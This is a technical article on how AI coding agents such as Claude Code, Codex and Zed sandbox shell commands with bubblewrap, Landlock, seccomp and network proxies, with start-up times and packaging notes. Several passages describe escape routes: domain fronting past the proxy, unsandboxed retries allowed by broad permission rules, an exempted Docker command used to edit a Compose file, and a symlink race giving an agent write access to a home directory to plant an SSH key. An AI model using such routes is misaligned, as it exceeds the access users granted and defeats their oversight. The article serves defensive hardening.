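Bubblewrap starts with an empty file tree, but Claude Code lets commands read nearly the whole machine. It mainly restricts writing, which it allows in the project, a temporary directory and any directories the user adds. The `permissions.blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` setting hides most of the home directory, which makes the sandbox more like Ada's bubblewrap example.

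The wrapper also supplies the network proxy, since bubblewrap can only share the host's connection or remove it. Programs such as `npm` and `curl` find the proxy through environment variables, and socat, a small relay program, carries their traffic to it. The proxy checks the hostname against the user's list and then looks up its address. It refuses the connection if the name resolves only to the developer's own machine or to a cloud server's metadata service, which can provide credentials.

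Programs that ignore the proxy variables can't connect at all. Anthropic lists most database drivers and plain `ssh` among them. The proxy doesn't decrypt traffic by default, so it relies on the hostname the program supplies. A hostile program may be able to name an allowed host and reach a different one behind the same service, a technique called domain fronting.

The list protects less in `bypassPermissions` mode, which turns off most approval prompts. In this mode, the proxy allows hosts that aren't on the list unless the user has explicitly denied them or set `strictAllowlist`. That setting is worth turning on when an agent works unattended in this mode.

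The optional seccomp filter blocks Unix sockets and allows internet sockets, the reverse of Ada's example policy. The empty network namespace can't fully block Unix sockets on its own. The filter matters most on WSL2, the Linux environment inside Windows. WSL starts Windows programs through a Unix socket, so without the filter a sandboxed command may be able to start a Windows program outside the sandbox.

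The filter also breaks some ordinary tasks, such as signing Git commits. In Apache Magpie's test of Claude Code's bubblewrap sandbox, signed commits failed with "No agent running" even after the user had allowed access to the signing program's socket. The filter blocks the `socket` call before the kernel checks any path, so adding more paths to the settings doesn't help.

Claude Code can also hide a password or token while letting a command use it. If Ada masks her GitHub token, the tests get a random placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real token when they send a request to GitHub. A malicious package that copies the environment gets only the placeholder. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to do this, and that feature is still experimental. Unless Ada names the hosts that may receive the token, the proxy inserts it in requests to every host on her list.

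Some of the wrapper's protections deal with files that don't exist yet. To stop a command from creating a settings file, Claude Code puts an empty read-only file at that path while the command runs and removes it afterward. If something kills the session first, the empty file remains and later prevents the user from saving settings. Claude Code also deletes files named `HEAD` and directories named `objects` or `refs` if they appear at the top of the project during a command. Together, these would make the project look like a bare Git repository, and Git could then read settings there that name programs to run.

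### Ways out of Claude Code's sandbox

When a command fails in the sandbox, the agent can request to rerun it outside the sandbox. Normally the user or a classifier has to approve the retry, but an existing permission rule can allow it automatically. For example, if a user has allowed `curl *` to avoid repeated prompts, the agent can rerun `curl` outside the sandbox without asking. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` disables these retries.

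Users can also exempt commands permanently. Docker doesn't work in the sandbox, so someone might exempt `docker compose *`. The agent could then edit the project's Compose file, which sets what Docker runs and which host directories it mounts, and run it with the user's full access.

The wrapper has had a serious bug in its own code, not in Bubblewrap's. According to GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*, versions before 0.0.16 didn't properly restrict the network if the policy listed no allowed domains, so a user who wanted the strictest setting could get a sandbox with network access. Anthropic reports a similar experience with its other products, in which the established isolation software held up and a custom proxy failed.

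### Why Codex moved from Landlock to bubblewrap

Codex originally used Landlock to restrict file access and a seccomp filter to block the network. That version, described in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025), needed neither user namespaces nor a separate program.

Landlock's main weakness was in overlapping file rules. A Landlock rule can only grant access, so if a policy makes `/repo` writable, another rule in the same policy can't make `/repo/.git` read-only. With bubblewrap, Codex mounts the whole filesystem read-only, mounts the project writable over that, and then mounts `.git` and `.codex` read-only again. Codex applies the mounts from the broadest path to the narrowest, so a policy can make `/repo` writable, hide `/repo/a` and still open `/repo/a/b` for writing.

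OpenAI added bubblewrap as an option in early February 2026 and made it the default on 11 March. When an incompatibility with older bubblewrap packages appeared, OpenAI fixed it without switching everyone back to Landlock. OpenAI wrote in the commit that switching back would weaken the default sandbox and break both the network proxy and the more detailed file policies.

Codex's sandbox, unlike Claude Code's, is on by default, and it blocks all network access unless the user changes the configuration. The proxy that limits traffic to chosen hosts is a separate setting, also off by default. A user who sets only `network_access = true` therefore gives commands access to the entire internet, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

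When the proxy is on, Codex connects it to the sandbox through a Unix socket, much as Claude Code does. Once that connection works, a seccomp filter stops the command from creating new Unix sockets. In April 2026, OpenAI fixed a flaw in the helper processes that carried the traffic. They were "dumpable", so another process under the same user might have been able to read or change their memory. The same property had let users take control of a helper process in setuid bubblewrap.

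### What broke on Ubuntu

Version 0.115.0, the first to use bubblewrap by default, included its own copy. On Ubuntu this copy failed with messages such as `bwrap: setting up uid map: Permission denied`, while the system's `/usr/bin/bwrap` worked on the same machines.

Ubuntu's AppArmor profile lets the program at `/usr/bin/bwrap` use user namespaces. Codex's copy of Bubblewrap did the same job but was at a different path, so it didn't have that permission. OpenAI solved the problem by using the system's copy when there is one.

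Using the system's copy of bubblewrap exposed Codex to old packages. Codex used the `--argv0` option, which first appeared in bubblewrap 0.9.0, while Ubuntu 20.04 still packages version 0.4.0. OpenAI's developers first made Codex fall back to its bundled copy when the system's copy lacked the option. Later in March, they made Codex keep using the system's copy and omit the option.

The current order is as follows:

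1. Codex uses the first `bwrap` it finds on the search path, but ignores any in the current working directory. A malicious repository therefore can't supply a fake `bwrap` at its top level.
2. If there is none, Codex shows a warning and uses its bundled copy.
3. Codex uses Landlock only if the user sets `use_legacy_landlock`, and only for policies simple enough for Landlock to express.

AppArmor can still block Bubblewrap on Ubuntu. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, Ubuntu 25.04's Bubblewrap package should work without further setup. On Ubuntu 24.04, an administrator may first have to install `apparmor-profiles`, copy `bwrap-userns-restrict` from `/usr/share/apparmor/extra-profiles/` to `/etc/apparmor.d/`, and load the copy with `apparmor_parser -r`.

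Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, a May 2026 version of the Claude Code documentation, gives a simpler profile that just lets `/usr/bin/bwrap` create user namespaces. Ubuntu's developers had decided against this kind of exemption, so the more restrictive profile in OpenAI's instructions is the safer choice.

Both agents can also fail inside a Docker container, which may not allow bubblewrap to mount a new `/proc` or create namespaces. Claude Code has a setting, `enableWeakerNestedSandbox`, that reuses the container's `/proc` and so exposes more information about other processes. OpenAI suggests relying on the container and turning off Codex's own sandbox. Code in a malicious project can then steal anything in the container, including the user's Codex login, so OpenAI recommends this only for trusted repositories. Its example container includes bubblewrap so that Codex can still use its own sandbox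 where the container's settings permit it.

### Other agents that use bubblewrap

Zed has sandboxed its agent's terminal commands by default since release 1.14. The sandbox requires a `bwrap` binary without the setuid bit. By default, the agent can't write outside the project, change anything in `.git` or use the network. It can ask the user for more access, though never for write access to `.git`.

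Zed's developers describe an attack on these requests that any agent built on bubblewrap has to consider:

1. An agent can already write to `/foo` and asks for write access to `/foo/bar`. The request looks harmless, so the user approves it.
2. Just before Zed starts bubblewrap, a second agent replaces `/foo/bar` with a symbolic link to `/home/alice`.
3. Zed asks bubblewrap to mount `/foo/bar`, and bubblewrap follows the link and mounts Alice's home directory with write access.
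4. The first agent adds an attacker's key to `~/.ssh/authorized_keys`, which lets the attacker log in to the machine.

The gap usually lasts only a few hundred microseconds, but an attacker can keep trying. Zed detects the swap and refuses to run the command. Bubblewrap's `--bind-fd` option helps against this kind of attack.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Zed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | No | Yes | Yes, since 1.14 |
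| Default network access | New hosts normally need approval | None | None |
| Project's `.git` directory | Writable, except hooks and configuration | Read-only | Read-only |
| Source of `bwrap` | System package | System package, or a bundled copy | Non-setuid program on the search path |

Because of the difference shown in the `.git` row, Claude Code can commit its changes from inside the sandbox, while a plain `git commit` fails in the default sandboxes of the other two.

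Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox* lists bubblewrap, socat and ripgrep (a file-search program) as Linux requirements for the sandbox, which it still describes as experimental. CodeBuddy, another coding agent, also uses bubblewrap but no longer needs socat.

Microsoft maintains a copy of Anthropic's runtime, *vscode-sandbox-runtime*, for its Visual Studio Code editor. The README describes isolation with bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux. The editor's documentation, *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*, warns that turning on the sandbox doesn't block the network by default, though a developer who switches from Codex could easily assume it does.

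Not all of these adopters chose bubblewrap independently, because Microsoft's package is a modified copy of Anthropic's. Their choice is still good evidence that bubblewrap is practical, since it works from an ordinary account and two large vendors have built quite different policies on it. The choice is much weaker evidence that bubblewrap resists attack better than nsjail or minijail, because none of these vendors has published a test of that. OpenAI's recorded objections to Landlock were partly about features, such as detailed file rules and the proxy.

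### Where vendors use containers, gVisor or virtual machines

Anthropic uses a stronger barrier when it runs code for many customers on its own servers. Code that Claude runs inside claude.ai runs in a temporary container with gVisor, a program that handles most system calls itself instead of passing them to the machine's kernel. A malicious program has to get past gVisor before it can exploit the host's kernel. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) reports that gVisor makes system calls slower and has trouble with some build tools.

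Anthropic accepts bubblewrap for Claude Code partly because Claude Code's users are developers, who can judge a shell command and interrupt the agent. That reasoning applies poorly to an agent that works overnight unsupervised.

Codex's cloud version runs in containers that OpenAI manages. The setup phase has network access and any secrets the user has configured, so it can download private packages. OpenAI removes the secrets and, by default, turns off network access before the agent starts. A local agent could use bubblewrap in the same way, with one sandbox for installing packages and another for running the tests.

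Other developers use Landlock without namespaces. Landstrip, a sandbox for coding agents, uses Landlock on Linux and accepts part of Anthropic's policy format, so a team with rules in that format could try it without rewriting all of them.

Wang and Zheng's Sandlock combines Landlock with a supervisor that makes decisions while the program runs. When a test tries to connect to a website, the kernel pauses the call. The supervisor then copies the address, checks the copy and makes the connection itself, so the test can't change the address after the check. Sandlock can also allow a particular kind of request to a particular page of a website, which none of the four tools can do.

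Sandlock needs Linux 6.12 or later, and it limits memory by adding up the address space a program requests. Wang and Zheng concede that cgroups are stronger against a program that deliberately tries to exhaust the machine. They also leave kernel flaws out of their threat model, so Sandlock isn't a replacement for gVisor or a virtual machine.

### How long does a sandbox take to start?

Wang and Zheng give approximate start-up times for several kinds of sandbox:

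| Sandbox | Approximate start-up time |
|---|---|
| Sandlock | 6 ms |
| Firejail or bubblewrap | 30 ms |
| Firecracker, a small virtual machine | 100 ms |
| gVisor | 200 ms |
| Docker without root | 300 ms |

An agent that runs 40 commands a minute would spend about 12 seconds of each minute starting Docker containers, which adds up over a long task. Starting bubblewrap sandboxes instead would take about 1.2 seconds per minute, a delay that is hard to notice.

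The table doesn't show which of the four tools is fastest, because it gives one figure for both Firejail and bubblewrap and omits nsjail and minijail. The figures also come from the developers of a competing tool, who don't list the options they used for Firejail and bubblewrap. Those options affect the figures because each extra mount, namespace or filter takes time to set up.

A fair test would give all four tools the same mounts, namespaces and filter on the same machine. A developer can get a rough figure for bubblewrap in a few seconds:

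```
time for i in $(seq 100); do
  bwrap --ro-bind / / --dev /dev --unshare-all /usr/bin/true
done
```

The time added by 100 sandboxes is the difference between this loop's time and its time without the `bwrap` options. This doesn't include the agent's own preparation. For example, if a Codex user hides all files that match a pattern such as `**/*.env`, Codex must search the project for them before it starts bubblewrap. In a large repository, this could take longer than creating the sandbox, so Codex lets users limit the search depth.

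Once a command is running, namespaces and bind mounts should slow it very little, because the program still calls the host kernel directly. A seccomp filter adds a short check to each system call. Anthropic's documentation describes the overhead of Claude Code's sandbox as minimal but notes that some file operations may be slightly slower. It gives no measurements.

### Which distributions include the tools?

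Bubblewrap is the easiest of the four to install. Debian, Ubuntu, Fedora, Red Hat Enterprise Linux, Arch Linux and Gentoo package it, and many desktops already have it.

The packaged version of bubblewrap varies considerably. Ubuntu 20.04 has 0.4.0, and Ubuntu 25.10 had 0.11.0 when it received the fix for the setuid flaw in May 2026. `--bind-fd` needs at least 0.10.0 and overlay mounts need 0.11.0, so an agent that uses the system's copy should check which options it supports. Codex may pick an old system package over its bundled copy, in which case updating Codex doesn't bring security fixes to the bubblewrap it runs.

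Debian, Fedora, Arch Linux, Gentoo, openSUSE and Mageia have packaged Firejail. Red Hat's commercially supported products don't include it, so a company that uses them would have to find another source and track security fixes itself.

Nsjail and minijail are less convenient for an agent that has to run on many people's computers. The copies in ChromeOS and Android don't help a developer with an ordinary Linux laptop. A team that chooses one of them would need to check whether each distribution its users run packages the tool, and build it from source where necessary.

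A team that distributes its own build of one of these tools also has to plan for Ubuntu. The tool can fail there, as Codex's copy of bubblewrap did, if it creates an unprivileged user namespace and no AppArmor profile covers its path.
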